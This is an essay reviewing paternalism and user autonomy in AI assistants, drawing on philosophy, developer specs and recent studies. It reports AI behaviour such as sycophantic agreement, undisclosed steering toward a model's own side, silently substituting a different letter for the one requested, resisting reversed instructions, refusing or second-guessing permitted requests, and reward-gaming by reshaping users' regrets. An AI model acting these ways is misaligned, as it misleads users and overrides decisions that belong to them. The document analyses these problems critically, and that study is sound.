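An assistant that follows a user's informed preferences can help when she hasn't worked out the consequences of her choice. If she has worked them out and still wants the same thing, the assistant has nothing to correct. Gabriel points out that, on Hume's view of reason, someone can have full information, reason well and still pursue any goal, including a harmful one.

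An assistant that followed Hannah's interests could object to harmful goals. Gabriel thinks people disagree relatively little about what well-being involves, and he lists goods such as health, security, shelter, education, autonomy and social relationships. But agreeing on these goods doesn't settle what the assistant should do about the holiday in Sicily. The house would give Hannah shelter and security, while the holiday might be her only chance this year to see her sister.

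Gabriel prefers to align AI with values, because moral principles can combine a person's directions with limits on what she may ask for. He doesn't want developers to build in the moral theory they believe, since that would impose it on people who reasonably disagree, so he looks for principles that people could agree on through a fair process. *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (2024) objects that his definition of values is too vague to put into practice, and proposes defining them as the criteria people use to make choices, excluding those that are merely instrumental. Hannah could then describe past choices that reflected her values, and the assistant might learn that she cares about family more than comfort. That would help it find her a suitable holiday or house, but wouldn't entitle it to choose one for her.

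### Seven ways to respond

If the assistant has good grounds for thinking the holiday is a bad idea by one of these standards, it still has several possible responses. Gerald Dworkin's three conditions for paternalism (interference, no consent, and the person's own good as the only reason) help to separate them. The reason for interfering can be the developer's, so we needn't decide whether software has beliefs. If the developer made its assistant refuse expensive bookings only because customers had sued over them, the refusals would not be paternalistic. The table assumes the reason is always Hannah's own good, except when the assistant simply books what she asked for.

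| Response | Does it interfere? | Has she consented? | Is it paternalistic? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Book the holiday | No | Yes | No |
| Book it and mention the delay | Disputed | To the booking | Disputed |
| Ask whether she still wants it | Hardly | Usually not | Hardly, unless it keeps asking |
| Hold the booking until tomorrow | Yes, mildly | Only if she asked for a waiting period | Usually |
| Book a cheaper holiday instead | Yes | No | Yes |
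| Refuse | Disputed | No | Disputed |
| Hide the expensive hotels | Yes | No | Yes |

Whether the assistant should ask Hannah first or tell her afterwards depends mostly on the cancellation terms. If she can cancel for free, the assistant can book the hotel and then mention the delay to the house. If she can't, it should mention the delay before it pays.

Holding the booking overnight resembles stopping Mill's man at the unsafe bridge. A soft paternalist could defend it as a way to find out whether Hannah knows about the delay, but asking her would normally be faster. Once she has answered, that defence no longer applies. If the price rises by £300 overnight, the hold also costs her that money.

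An assistant can offer her a cheaper holiday, but booking one without asking spends her money on something she didn't choose. Hiring a car for the motorcyclist is the same mistake.

Secret steering is worse than refusing or substituting. If the assistant refuses, Hannah can book the hotel herself. If it books a campsite in Wales instead, she will see the confirmation and can complain. But if it lies and tells her the Sicilian hotel is full, she has no reason to look further. The order of a list is a less obvious case, because the hotels have to appear in some order. Sorting them openly by price is harmless, but putting the cheapest first under the heading "best match for you" is deceptive if the assistant knows she would prefer the others.

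### Whether refusing interferes with anyone

A refusal seems to leave Hannah as free as she was before she asked. She can still go to Sicily, and she can probably book the trip herself in ten minutes. Nobody thinks a travel agent restricts a customer's liberty by declining her business. Dworkin's definition of paternalism covers omissions as well as acts, but only those that interfere with a person's liberty or autonomy.

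This seems to depend on what Hannah was entitled to, as it did when the wife hid her sleeping pills from her husband. If Hannah pays a monthly fee for an assistant that the developer advertises as able to book travel, she has some claim to its help. She has a stronger complaint if it buys flights she can't cancel and then declines to book the hotel, because that leaves her worse off than if she had never asked.

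It also matters whether she can get help elsewhere. More than a billion people use standalone AI systems each month, according to *Positive Alignment* (Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues, 2026). If a few companies supplied nearly all these systems and trained them to refuse the same requests, people could not easily avoid the refusals by switching. The effect would be closer to a regulation than to one travel agent's decision, especially for people who depend on an assistant because they have a disability or can't read the local language.

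A refusal can be objectionable even if it interferes with nobody. If an assistant won't book the holiday because it thinks Hannah ought to save, it substitutes its judgement for hers, which is what Shiffrin objects to. Refusing because the website looks fraudulent doesn't do this, at least until she has checked the website and asked again. Dworkin's example of the professor who wouldn't recommend his student is also a refusal. So there is a good case for calling the assistant's refusal paternalistic in its reasons when it refuses because Hannah ought to save. That refusal meets Dworkin's interference condition only if she had a claim to the help or couldn't get it elsewhere.

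### Whether advice can be paternalistic

Telling Hannah about the eight-month delay takes no option away from her, and Mill allowed people to press advice on others who didn't want it. But the philosopher George Tsai argues in *Rational Persuasion as Paternalism* (2014) that giving someone good reasons can still be paternalistic when the adviser distrusts her ability to find or weigh them, conveys that distrust, and intrudes before she has had a chance to think the matter through herself.

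Suppose Hannah, who keeps a careful budget, has just begun to describe a holiday she is considering when the assistant interrupts with a chart of her savings. The chart tells her nothing new, and the assistant has done the thinking she was about to do herself. A friend who did this once would be tactless, but one who did it before every large purchase would be treating her as someone who can't manage money. But if the assistant knew something she didn't, such as that the seller of a house she likes wants to complete by the spring, telling her needn't express any doubt about her judgement.

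An assistant's warning can be insulting even if software has no opinions of its own, because somebody may have designed it to single out people whose judgement it rates as poor. This is the case if the assistant warns Hannah only because its records suggest that she is impulsive. A reminder that every customer gets before every payment over £1,000 seems to express no opinion of her, much like the label on a cigarette packet. Personalisation can therefore make a warning both more useful and more insulting.

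Tsai's argument fits Dworkin's 1988 account of autonomy fairly well. If autonomy is a capacity to reflect on one's own desires, advice can support it by giving a person something to reflect on, or interfere with it by doing the reflecting for her. The interference is usually very slight, though, and the assistant can avoid most of it with better timing. It can let Hannah choose a hotel, mention the house once before paying, and then do as she says. Saying nothing can harm her if she has misread her bank balance.

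### Whether to train assistants for well-being

Developers can't write a rule for every request, so they need a general aim for training. Tan and colleagues argue that this aim shouldn't be to satisfy people's preferences, because people construct preferences from their reasons and values, and these preferences change over time and between contexts. Hannah may have no fixed view about how many months of waiting a fortnight in Sicily is worth. If the assistant infers an answer from her bank statements, it may have invented the preference it claims to serve. Tan and colleagues accept learning from preferences for narrow tasks in which people are willing to weigh everything on one scale. They propose that a general-purpose assistant should instead follow the standards of a good assistant, and that everyone with a stake in those standards should negotiate them.

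This suggests an answer to the charge of paternalism. An assistant that overruled Hannah would be bad at its job, because part of that job is leaving a client's decisions to the client. But the job is new and combines several older ones. A secretary would simply book the holiday, whereas a financial adviser who said nothing about the deposit would be negligent. Negotiation could settle which standard applies, as law and professional custom have done for fiduciaries. But Hannah may not have taken part in the negotiation, and other people's agreement doesn't count as her consent.

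Laukkonen and colleagues, who include researchers at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, want AI systems to actively support human flourishing. They argue that most alignment research tries to prevent harm, and that a system can be harmless without doing people much good. They compare this to psychology, which concentrated on illness for most of the twentieth century and only later began to study what makes lives go well. They also suggest that training models towards flourishing might prevent faults such as flattery, which developers otherwise fix one at a time, sometimes after the faults have caused harm. The idea is attractive, but they support the comparison by citing findings that positive psychology can reduce psychiatric symptoms in people, which is weak evidence of how a language model responds to training.

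They accept that such a system could become paternalistic if it pushed users to live by hidden assumptions about the good life. They respond by distinguishing "consented guidance", in which users authorise a system to help them act on their own higher-order goals, from "technocratic imposition", in which somebody else defines or enforces those goals. Some people could choose an assistant that simply follows instructions, and others could choose one that supports their long-term development.

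*Position: We Need Large Language Models Optimized For Our Well-Being* (Anderson, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) makes a more specific proposal. In the usual training method, people choose between two possible answers, and the model is trained to give more answers like the chosen one. This works well for code or a summary, whose quality people can judge immediately, but less well for advice about someone's life. The paper's example is a user who keeps asking whether a romantic interest who rarely replies is just busy. A reassuring answer may be the best one each time, but weeks of reassurance can stop the user from facing the truth, and comparing single answers would not penalise this repeated reassurance.

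They therefore want providers to offer at least one opt-in mode that they train and evaluate for long-term well-being. Users would pick one of three roles:

- A concierge does what the user asks, so it would book Hannah's holiday.
- A collaborator thinks the matter through with her, and might work out what a cheaper week would do to the date of the house.
- A coach challenges her. It might point out that in March she said the house mattered more than anything else this year.

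They describe three kinds of training signal for such a mode, each requiring more resources than the last. The first is to score single answers for features that psychologists associate with well-being, such as keeping emotional support separate from agreement. The second is to train another model to predict, partway through a conversation, how things will turn out. The third is to ask people days or weeks later whether they regret what they did, and to prefer the conversations that ended better.

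They answer the paternalism objection by saying that users choose the mode, see brief reasons when the model pushes back, and can overrule it or switch it off. They concede that some paternalism would remain, because defaults, labels and screen design can steer people, and they think auditors should check these too.

This is a good answer for people who have chosen the coach. If Hannah asked it to challenge her and can still tell it to book, she can hardly complain that it interferes with her. The answer is weaker if the provider makes the coach the default. Anderson and colleagues also draw a comparison with a diligent parent, who doesn't give in to every request for candy, but a parent has authority over a child that nobody has over Hannah. Their comparison with a mentor is closer, because an adult picks a mentor and can ignore the advice.

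If a developer trains an assistant on delayed outcomes, rewarding it when users later report less regret, the assistant can earn the reward by changing what users regret as well as by giving better advice. A coach that gradually persuaded Hannah that holidays are a waste of money would score well every time she stayed at home. Carroll and colleagues found the same incentive in recommender systems that change their users' tastes. Measuring outcomes over a longer period might make the problem worse, because the assistant would have more time to change her.

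People who put user choice first would keep the present default. Anderson and colleagues describe this opposing view as holding that most users want an easy-to-use system that doesn't confront them, and that they could find one that pursued their long-term well-being intrusive or moralising. This view avoids most of the paternalism objection. Critics reply that it abandons people to their impulses, and that a model trained to please isn't really deferring to anyone's choices.

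The second criticism seems right. A model that tells Hannah she deserves Sicily, because people tend to like hearing such things, shows no more respect for her decision than one that tells her plainly about the eight months and then books the hotel. Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues (2024) add in *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* that the people who compare answers during training may be quite unlike the people who later use the model. So someone who puts user choice first has good reason to object to this kind of training, because they want the assistant to obey Hannah's decision, which requires neither flattery nor the approval of strangers.

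Gabriel and colleagues take a position between the two sides, holding that assistants should not harm their users' well-being but leaving open whether they should try to improve it. They think deference to users needs limits, and that both users and principles chosen by society should guide which parts of well-being matter in a given case. They expect people to keep asking developers "Who gave you the right to decide?" A duty not to harm is easier to justify than a duty to improve, but it doesn't clearly settle Hannah's case, because to call booking the holiday harmful, we must already have decided that an eight-month delay is worse for her than missing Sicily.

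### The Anchoring Problem

When the coach reminds Hannah of what she said in March, she might reply that she no longer cares about the house. A personalised adviser is supposed to help people live better by their own values, but those values change. Lang (2025) calls this the Anchoring Problem in *Dropping Anchor or Chasing the Horizon?*. The adviser can "drop anchor" and keep to the values its user started with, or "chase the horizon" and adopt whatever values she now says she holds.

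Lang imagines an adviser that builds two models of its user, one of her as she is and one of her as she would like to be, and gives the advice that it predicts will bring them closest together. A lapsed vegetarian asks it whether to eat the meat dish that a generous host has offered her. It appeals to her wish to be a vegetarian, and she answers that she has no such wish. Lang sees three possible explanations:

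- The adviser's picture of her was wrong from the beginning.
- The picture was right, but her values have really changed.
- Her values haven't changed, but she denies them, perhaps because she can't live up to them or doesn't know herself well.

An adviser that always holds people to their earlier goals will treat every change of mind as a lapse, but if it always goes along with their latest wishes, it will help them make excuses.

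Lang's solution is "co-reasoning", in which the adviser and the user give each other reasons. If the user says she *never* held a value, that suggests the first explanation; saying she *no longer* holds it suggests the second. The adviser should ask her to explain further when the change is large, sudden and poorly motivated. If she feels she has betrayed herself, that is some evidence of weakness of will, while a feeling that the old value is now foreign to her is evidence of real change. If the evidence is unclear, the adviser should leave its models as they are for now.

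Lang admits that such signs can mislead. Huckleberry Finn helps Jim escape slavery while believing that this is wrong and feeling guilty. An adviser that relied on his guilt and his considered beliefs would have told him to turn Jim in.

Lang uses a distinction from the philosopher Agnes Callard to identify weakness of will. In an extrinsic conflict, someone has two values that are compatible in principle but can't satisfy both on this occasion, such as a visitor who loves hiking and Beethoven but has only one day in a town. In an intrinsic conflict, the values oppose each other, as when someone sees meat both as a pleasure and as something that should never count as one. Lang holds that weakness of will occurs only in intrinsic conflicts. But Hannah's conflict looks extrinsic, because with more money she could have both the house and the holiday. If she concluded after careful thought that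 she should save, then booked the trip at midnight after a bad day at work, she would be weak-willed, and an adviser using Lang's test would miss it.

An adviser can also create the values it claims to have discovered. If Hannah trusts the adviser's judgement more than her own, it may turn her into a saver by telling her that she really is one. Lang proposes that people should choose how strongly their adviser tries to influence them, and that it should hold back by default.

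The Anchoring Problem is much less serious once we separate advice from authority. Lang's adviser keeps its picture of the user until she has explained herself, but it can't veto her choices. So even if Hannah doesn't convince the assistant that she has changed, it should still book the holiday, because the money is hers and she has decided how to spend it. The values she held last March are a good reason to remind her of the house, but they don't justify overruling her now.

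A user can consent in advance to having a request refused. Suppose that in March she told the assistant not to let her touch her savings for six months, whatever she said later. If she asks for the money in July and the assistant refuses, it is doing what Odysseus's men did when they kept him tied to the mast, as he had ordered. The assistant should confirm such an arrangement carefully and make sure it includes an end date and an exception for emergencies.

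Lang argues that nobody can coherently use a personalised assistant to subject herself to a dictatorial AI that disregards her perspective, even if she believes it knows better. Gerald Dworkin would allow more, since he thinks a person who freely chooses to obey someone else can be autonomous. They could probably agree about Hannah's six-month arrangement, because it serves a goal she set herself.

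### What OpenAI and Anthropic ask of their models

OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, sets out how its models should behave in its Model Spec. In the 2025 versions, the company aimed to give users as much autonomy as was safe and feasible. It told its models to be especially careful about paternalism when a user's goals seemed bad for the user, and to raise the matter only where reasonable people would broadly agree that doing so helps. A model could voice a concern, but it then had to respect the user's wish to go ahead. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* explained that the company wanted the document to cover every reason for its models to refuse a request.

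OpenAI has since revised the document. According to its *Model Release Notes* (2026), an August 2026 update clarified how assistants should handle false or unsupported premises. This is relevant if Hannah says she will still have the deposit by next summer, because an assistant can correct her arithmetic without questioning what she cares about. Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* (2026), which tracks the company's announcements, lists a further update on 29 October with clearer guidance on topics including human intent, memory and personalisation.

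Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), the equivalent document for the assistant Claude, puts more emphasis on well-being. Anthropic wants Claude to respect people's right to make decisions about their own lives, and to give weight to their long-term flourishing as well as their immediate wishes. If someone wants help with something legal that endangers only themselves, Claude should weigh their welfare against their autonomy and generally err on the side of autonomy. This would apply to the motorcyclist who rides without a helmet where that is legal. Anthropic also tells Claude not to do something different from what the user asked for, and to say when it is declining instead of quietly doing a worse job. These instructions rule out booking the campsite in Wales or hiding the expensive hotels.

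Both companies' assistants would probably book Hannah's holiday, perhaps after a remark about the house. The companies differ more in their reasoning. An assistant that weighs her welfare against her autonomy treats her decision as what Groll calls "substantially decisive", even if her autonomy nearly always outweighs her welfare. In 2025 OpenAI instructed its model to voice its concern and then respect the user's wish. That is closer to treating her decision as "structurally decisive", as a doctor should treat Bob's refusal of a feeding tube. Both companies make exceptions for suicide and self-harm, so neither assistant would help Arneson's Tom.

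They also differ in how much they rely on rules. Anthropic mostly prefers broad principles, because people can apply specific rules badly in situations nobody anticipated, but it keeps a few absolute prohibitions for the highest stakes. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* stresses that people need to understand why an AI system treats them as it does, so that they can question it. Judgement should serve Hannah better in unusual cases, such as when she wants to spend the deposit on a last trip with a dying parent. But she can read a published rule before she signs up and learn when the assistant will question or refuse her requests, which makes it easier to say that she agreed to it.

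## What studies find about autonomy in the use of AI assistants

OpenAI and Anthropic publish documents about how their assistants should treat someone like Hannah, but finding out how assistants actually treat people requires other evidence. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), the largest study so far, comes partly from Anthropic and analysed 1.5 million conversations that people had with Claude between 12 and 19 December 2025. To protect users' privacy, language models rated the conversations and summarised groups of similar ones.

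Sharma and colleagues call a person disempowered to the extent that her beliefs are inaccurate, her value judgements don't reflect her values, or her actions don't fit those values. Their example is someone deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. An assistant might wrongly tell her that the land is scrub. It might pressure her into ranking jobs above wildlife when she cares more about wildlife. Or it might draft a public comment for her that doesn't express her view.

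A transcript rarely shows what someone's values are, so the study mostly measures the *potential* for disempowerment, of three kinds:

- Reality distortion: the assistant confirms or invents things that may well be false, such as a government plot against the user.
- Value judgement distortion: the user hands moral judgements to the assistant, for instance by asking it whether she is a good person.
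- Action distortion: the user hands over decisions or actions that depend on her values, such as what to write to her boyfriend.

Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, severe reality distortion, occurred in 0.076 percent of conversations, and the other two each occurred in between 0.01 and 0.1 percent. But at the 0.076 percent rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe reality distortion. Moderate or severe potential of any kind was much more common in conversations about relationships and lifestyle (about 8 percent) than in those about software (under 1 percent).

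Sharma and colleagues also found signs of actual harm. In 0.048 percent of conversations the user seemed to have adopted a false belief, and in 0.018 percent the user seemed to have acted against their own values. Users in the second group had often sent a message Claude wrote for them and regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". These figures are probably too low, because many people who regret following advice never tell the assistant.

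The figures for potential are harder to interpret. A user who asks Claude to write every message to her boyfriend may be losing her own voice, or she may know what she wants to say and be bad at writing. The ratings are also rough. Over 95 percent of the model's ratings were within one level of a human's, but there are only four levels (none, mild, moderate and severe), so a rater who always answered "mild" would be within one level of everything except "severe". The study covers only Claude, and it examines each conversation separately, so it can't show whether a person grows more dependent over time.

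Other data suggest that people usually stay in charge. *Human-AI Collaboration at Scale* (2026) rated about 250,000 chatbot conversations on a five-level scale, from AI acting alone to complete human control. In 72 percent, the person led and the AI assisted, while 18.2 percent fell in the two levels with the least human input. But a person can lead a conversation and still end up worse off. Many of the users whose fears of persecution Claude confirmed had led their conversations. They raised the suspicions, asked Claude to confirm them and built on its answers.

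### Why approval is a poor guide

Sharma and colleagues sampled more than 500,000 conversations from late 2024 to late 2025 that Claude's users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for any of the three kinds of disempowerment got a higher share of thumbs-up than conversations in general. So did conversations in which users had apparently adopted false beliefs. The share was lower than usual only when users showed signs, often expressions of regret, that they had judged or acted against their own values.

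This matters because developers often train assistants on people's approval, which, as Anderson and colleagues point out, can reward answers that later prove bad for the user. Developers train a "preference model" to predict how people will judge answers, then train the assistant to give answers that this model scores highly. Suppose a woman asks whether her boyfriend is manipulating her. One answer says he is and tells her to leave, and another asks what he did and what she wants from the relationship. If 70 percent of people approve of the first answer and 60 percent approve of the second, training will favour the first, even if nobody at the company wants an assistant that judges a man solely on his girlfriend's complaints.

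The tendency to agree with users or flatter them, which researchers call "sycophancy", was the most common source of reality distortion in the study, well ahead of invention. People can sincerely approve of an answer because it has misled them, so a thumbs-up can be unreliable evidence of what they want. It still looks like better evidence than a click, and the Twitter audit relied on people's stated wishes for that reason.

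Sharma and colleagues also tested whether a preference model would reward such answers. They wrote 360 prompts designed to elicit disempowering responses, generated 32 responses to each, and used one of Anthropic's preference models to select among them. The selected responses were disempowering about as often as the responses overall, so the preference model neither worsened the problem nor reduced it. Anthropic had trained it to favour honesty and harmlessness as well as helpfulness, so a model trained on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings alone might do worse. The grading was also unreliable, and two responses with the same advice sometimes got different grades only because one added "but you know best".

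Another possibility is that many people like being told what to do. Sharma and colleagues accept that the ratings might reflect "a robust human desire to defer". If so, a developer that trains its assistant to hand decisions back to users is overruling their preference for their own good. The developer can defend this when users later regret deferring, but less easily when they never do, unless they have no regrets because they still believe something false.

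### Six tests of support for agency

Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues (2025), in *HUMANAGENCYBENCH*, tested models on invented requests instead of collecting real conversations. They define human agency as the capacity to shape one's future willingly through action, and divide an assistant's support for it into six dimensions:

| Dimension | What earns a high score | Average score (%) |
|---|---|---|
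| Ask Clarifying Questions | Asking for crucial missing information | 12.8 |
| Avoid Value Manipulation | Accepting the user's odd values and acting on them | 41.6 |
| Correct Misinformation | Pointing out a false statement without being asked | 30.7 |
| Defer Important Decisions | Declining to make a major life decision for the user | 38.7 |
| Encourage Learning | Guiding a student without giving away the answer | 30.5 |
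| Maintain Social Boundaries | Declining to become the user's partner or financial adviser | 37.2 |

GPT-4.1 generated 500 requests for each dimension, and another OpenAI model, o3, scored the responses of 20 assistants. Each response started with ten points and lost some for each fault. In one test, a student asked for help understanding a statistics problem without being told the answer. An assistant lost seven points for giving the answer and four for not asking guiding questions. Claude 3 Haiku explained everything and scored zero, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet suggested an experiment for the student to try and scored ten.

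Anthropic's models had the highest scores overall, and scored 60.7 percent on deferring important decisions, compared with 21.2 percent for OpenAI's. But Anthropic's models had the lowest score on avoiding value manipulation, 23.3 percent, while Meta's had the highest, 56.2 percent. The tests of value manipulation involved users with very strange priorities, such as someone who cares about palindromic numbers and will give up money for them. This user resembles Rawls's grass counter, and Anthropic's models were the most likely to steer him back towards the money.

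It is debatable whether high scores mean greater respect for users. In the tests of important decisions, the user asks the assistant to decide, explains why, and promises to act on the answer. Sturgeon and colleagues added these reasons because without them the models nearly always declined. They think an assistant that decides in a single reply, knowing few details, makes the user less the source of her own actions. That is a sensible reason for caution before telling a stranger to quit her job. But a patient who asks her doctor to choose for her is exercising her autonomy, and a doctor who agreed would score lower on this benchmark.

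People also disagree about what supports agency. When 468 people scored some of the same responses, the average agreement between one person and the rest was 0.32, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. They agreed least about what encourages learning. The o3 model's agreement with the average person was higher, at 0.58.

Developers have since replaced the models in this test, so its rankings are of little use for judging today's assistants. The closest later test, *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues, 2026), ran 48,540 simulated conversations with ten leading models. The models showed the desired behaviour in 68.7 percent of the relevant tests and avoided the harmful behaviour in only 53.1 percent. These totals can't be compared with the earlier scores because they combine 809 measures, which cover physical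 health, privacy and other subjects as well as agency. The standards also come from experts and published research, not from the user. For example, an assistant that does a student's task without teaching her anything counts as harmful, even if she asked for exactly that.

### What people say they want

In *Invisible Paternalism in Agentic IS*, Mihale-Wilson (2025) asked 305 people about 23 everyday scenarios in which an assistant was proactive to varying degrees. Participants broadly accepted what Mihale-Wilson calls soft paternalism, which here seems to mean milder kinds of unrequested help, not Feinberg's doctrine. They consistently resisted assistants that acted entirely on their own, even in some cases where they didn't think this reduced their autonomy.

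An example makes that last result less surprising. If an assistant notices that the motorcyclist's insurance is about to expire and renews it on the same terms, it has done what she would have done herself, and she can still cancel. She may feel that she has lost no control over her life but still be annoyed that nobody asked her. Groll's account explains this well, because the assistant made a decision that was hers to make. But people might also resist because they expect software to make mistakes with their money.

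In *AI and Agency*, Iyer, Xu and colleagues (2026) ran two studies with a nationally representative sample of Americans who use generative AI. In the first, they asked what people aspire to use it for, to capture their long-term preferences rather than immediate desires they often regret. People mainly valued practical uses, such as completing tasks, finding information and learning, and reported benefits from these uses. They mentioned social and emotional benefits less often. In the second study, people who felt more able to shape what the AI produced also felt more in control and reported larger gains in what they could do. People who are already good with computers may both feel in control and get more out of the AI, so this result doesn't show that adding controls makes people more capable.

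These aspirations fit some of the conversation data. In Sharma and colleagues' study, many of the uses with the lowest rates of disempowerment potential were practical ones that people value, and conversations about relationships had the highest rate. However, someone who aspires to use AI for learning can still have good reason to ask it about her marriage one night, and a survey of her general aspirations is weak evidence about what she wants at that moment.

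*AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency* (2026), by researchers at Google's Jigsaw unit and elsewhere, closely studied 51 daily chatbot users in the United States, Germany and Singapore. They consistently linked using AI to feeling more able to act. The researchers warn that an immediate psychological boost may not lead to material or lasting gains. The sample also leaves out people who tried a chatbot and gave it up because it didn't help.

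### Advice that leans towards the model's own side

A chatbot can influence people without their noticing, which surveys are bad at detecting. Pradhan, Fore and colleagues (2026), in *Advising or Convincing?*, tested six models on 220 questions that have no agreed answer, such as whether governments should cancel student debt or whether to report a colleague's mistake. They first made each model pick a side. Then, in new conversations, they asked it to argue for a given side, discuss the question with a user who leaned one way, or advise a user who leaned one way and had to decide.

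Two other language models scored each reply from −4, strongly against the side the model had picked, to +4, strongly for it. If *a* is the score when the user leans towards the model's side and *b* is the score when the user leans the other way, then

$$m = \frac{a + b}{2} \qquad\text{and}\qquad d = \frac{a - b}{2}$$

*m* measures how far the reply favours the model's own side, and *d* measures how far it follows the user. Suppose a model picks cancelling student debt. If its reply scores +3 with a user who favours cancelling and +1 with a user who opposes it, *m* is 2 and *d* is 1, so the model mostly argues for its own view. If the scores are +4 and −4, *m* is 0 and *d* is 4, so the model agrees with each user.

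All six models could argue for either side almost perfectly when asked to, with an average *d* of 3.87. When they discussed public policy with a user who leaned one way, GPT-5.6 Terra and two others mostly followed the user, Grok 4.6 pushed its own side, and Claude Sonnet 5 and Muse Glimmer 30B gave no verdict in about 88 percent of replies. But when forced to choose, Muse took a strong position on 73 percent of the policy questions and Sonnet on only 4 percent. All six models pushed their own side more than four times as hard on moral questions as on policy.

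In the discussions, the models also gave one-sided criticism of the user's position in 46 percent of replies when they had picked the opposing side, compared with 16 percent when they had picked the same side. In 85 percent of these critical replies, the model did not disclose its own view. Models disclosed their views more often when the user had to make the decision, but still in fewer than one in five replies.

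A useful adviser sometimes criticises a user's opinion, but the user can't tell where a model's criticism comes from. If she leans towards reporting her colleague and gets four arguments against it, she may assume that the arguments on that side are stronger, not knowing that the model might have given her the same four arguments if she had leaned the other way. Gerald Dworkin's requirement of procedural independence applies here because she can't reflect properly on advice if she doesn't know that it is one-sided. Pradhan and colleagues want models to disclose their positions, though they cite evidence that warning people about a biased assistant doesn't reliably reduce its influence.

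On the evidence so far, this steering isn't paternalism, because nothing suggests that the models or their developers do it for the user's good. It is closer to the substitution of judgement that Shiffrin objects to. Models that follow the user also create a problem, because a person who hears only her own opinion, better expressed, becomes more confident for no good reason.

The experiment has important limits. A model's "own side" is only the side it picked when forced to choose, which needn't be a belief. The researchers wrote one English prompt for each kind of request, tested single replies instead of long conversations, and had no human ratings to check the scores against. In the three models whose weights are public, they could often tell from a model's internal activity whether it had picked the user's side. Altering that activity reversed the slant of the replies in two of the three,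 so the choice seems to reflect something that influences the advice, at least in those models.

### When an assistant holds users to their past

An assistant can also favour a user's earlier wishes over their current ones. Yang (2026), in *When History Overrides Intent*, had six models spend ten rounds discussing an executive's decision to remove an employee called Alex. The executive, played by a program, then reversed course and asked for an email or announcement that contradicted the earlier discussion. GPT-5.5 wrote it in all 45 trials, Kimi K2.6 in 26 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 4. Claude usually asked the executive to explain or reconsider first. When the same requests came without the earlier conversation, Claude and the four other models tested this way always wrote the text.

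Claude resisted whichever option contradicted the conversation so far, whether that was bringing Alex back or closing the position for good. Concern for Alex therefore doesn't seem to explain its resistance. This is Lang's Anchoring Problem in practice, with an adviser that anchors to the earlier conversation without being asked to.

Yang then tested how people respond in an experiment with 360 Americans. Each participant managed an imaginary $10,000 investment, wrote a letter supporting it with an assistant, and later decided to withdraw and asked for a letter cancelling the investment. The assistant's replies were scripted. For one group of 60 people, it wrote a letter that suspended the investment instead of cancelling it, without mentioning the change, and 45 of them sent it. They rated how much the assistant questioned their decision at 2.57 out of seven, barely above the 2.52 given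 by people whose assistant had obeyed.

When the assistant openly objected, only 47 to 60 percent of people sent a letter, compared with 88 percent when it obeyed. Every letter they sent after an objection was a cancellation. Asking permission to give its view had a similar effect, with 61 percent sending a letter. Even a polite question can stop people from doing what they had decided to do, which is a reason to save such questions for decisions that matter.

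Hannah would notice if her assistant booked the campsite in Wales, but Yang's experiment suggests that she might miss a subtler substitution, such as a message telling her sister that she *might* come. However, the money in the experiment was imaginary, and participants could ask for changes to the letter but couldn't edit it themselves. Some may also have changed their minds. Of the 45 who sent the suspension letter, 34 said afterwards that they wanted a suspension, as did 26 of the 60 whose assistant had obeyed them. The clearest failures are the 11 cases in which participants sent the suspension letter but still said that they wanted to cancel the investment.

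### When somebody else bears the cost

Mishra, Beniwal and colleagues (2026), in *When Pleasing the User Compromises Care*, studied the opposite fault, in which an assistant gives way when it should hold firm. They wrote 450 cases from clinical guidance, in which a user asks about care for an elderly parent, a child or an animal. In some conversations the user kept asking for a worse option, such as acid-suppressing medicine for a baby who merely spits up milk. The researchers took the cases that each model had first answered well and counted how many it got wrong within five replies:

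| Model | No stated preference (%) | User prefers worse care (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.9 | 33.9 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 15.8 | 44.4 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 27.5 | 37.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 19.3 | 70.2 |

An assistant that refuses to recommend the medicine protects the baby from a parent's mistake rather than overruling the parent about the parent's own good, so the refusal isn't purely paternalistic. Even Mill allowed interference to prevent harm to others.

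The researchers also tested a version without a third party. In 112 of the eldercare cases, either the patient or the patient's adult child asked for the worse option. The patient's request raised the rate of bad advice by 35.4 percentage points and the child's by 33.4, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The two requests should carry different weight, because a competent patient may refuse good treatment for herself, whereas her child is supposed to follow her wishes or serve her interests. Yet the models asked about the patient's wishes, or suggested checking them, in only 12.6 percent of the replies where they first gave way to the child.

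Even with the patient, an assistant can give way without respecting her. Bob's doctor has to accept his refusal of a feeding tube, but she doesn't have to tell him that refusing is medically sensible. An assistant that changes its medical opinion to suit a patient leaves her to decide with worse information. The study also counts an assistant as agreeing to the worse option if it merely permits that option, so some of the replies counted as failures may have been more respectful than a changed medical opinion.

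The automatic scoring probably exaggerates the effect. In a small set of matched conversations, a preference for worse care raised the rate of bad advice by 46.7 points according to the language model's scores, but by 20.0 and 16.7 points according to two medical trainees. The simulated users also kept asking for the worse option, and nobody knows how often real caregivers do that.

### What each study takes autonomy to be

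These studies use similar words for quite different things, and most of the differences follow old philosophical disputes.

| Study | What it looks for | Closest philosophical idea |
|---|---|---|
| Sharma and colleagues | Judgements and actions that fit the user's own values, and accurate beliefs | Gerald Dworkin's authenticity and procedural independence |
| Sturgeon and colleagues | Users who learn and make their own big decisions | Mostly substantive independence |
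| Archiwaranguprok and colleagues | Behaviour that experts consider good for users | An objective theory of welfare |
| Mihale-Wilson; Iyer and colleagues | Users' own sense of control, and what they accept or aspire to | Reflective preference, in the question about aspirations |
| Pradhan and colleagues | Influence that the user can't see | Procedural independence |
| Yang | Actions that match the user's latest instruction | Feinberg's and Groll's authority |
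| Mishra and colleagues | Clinically appropriate care | An objective standard of the patient's good |

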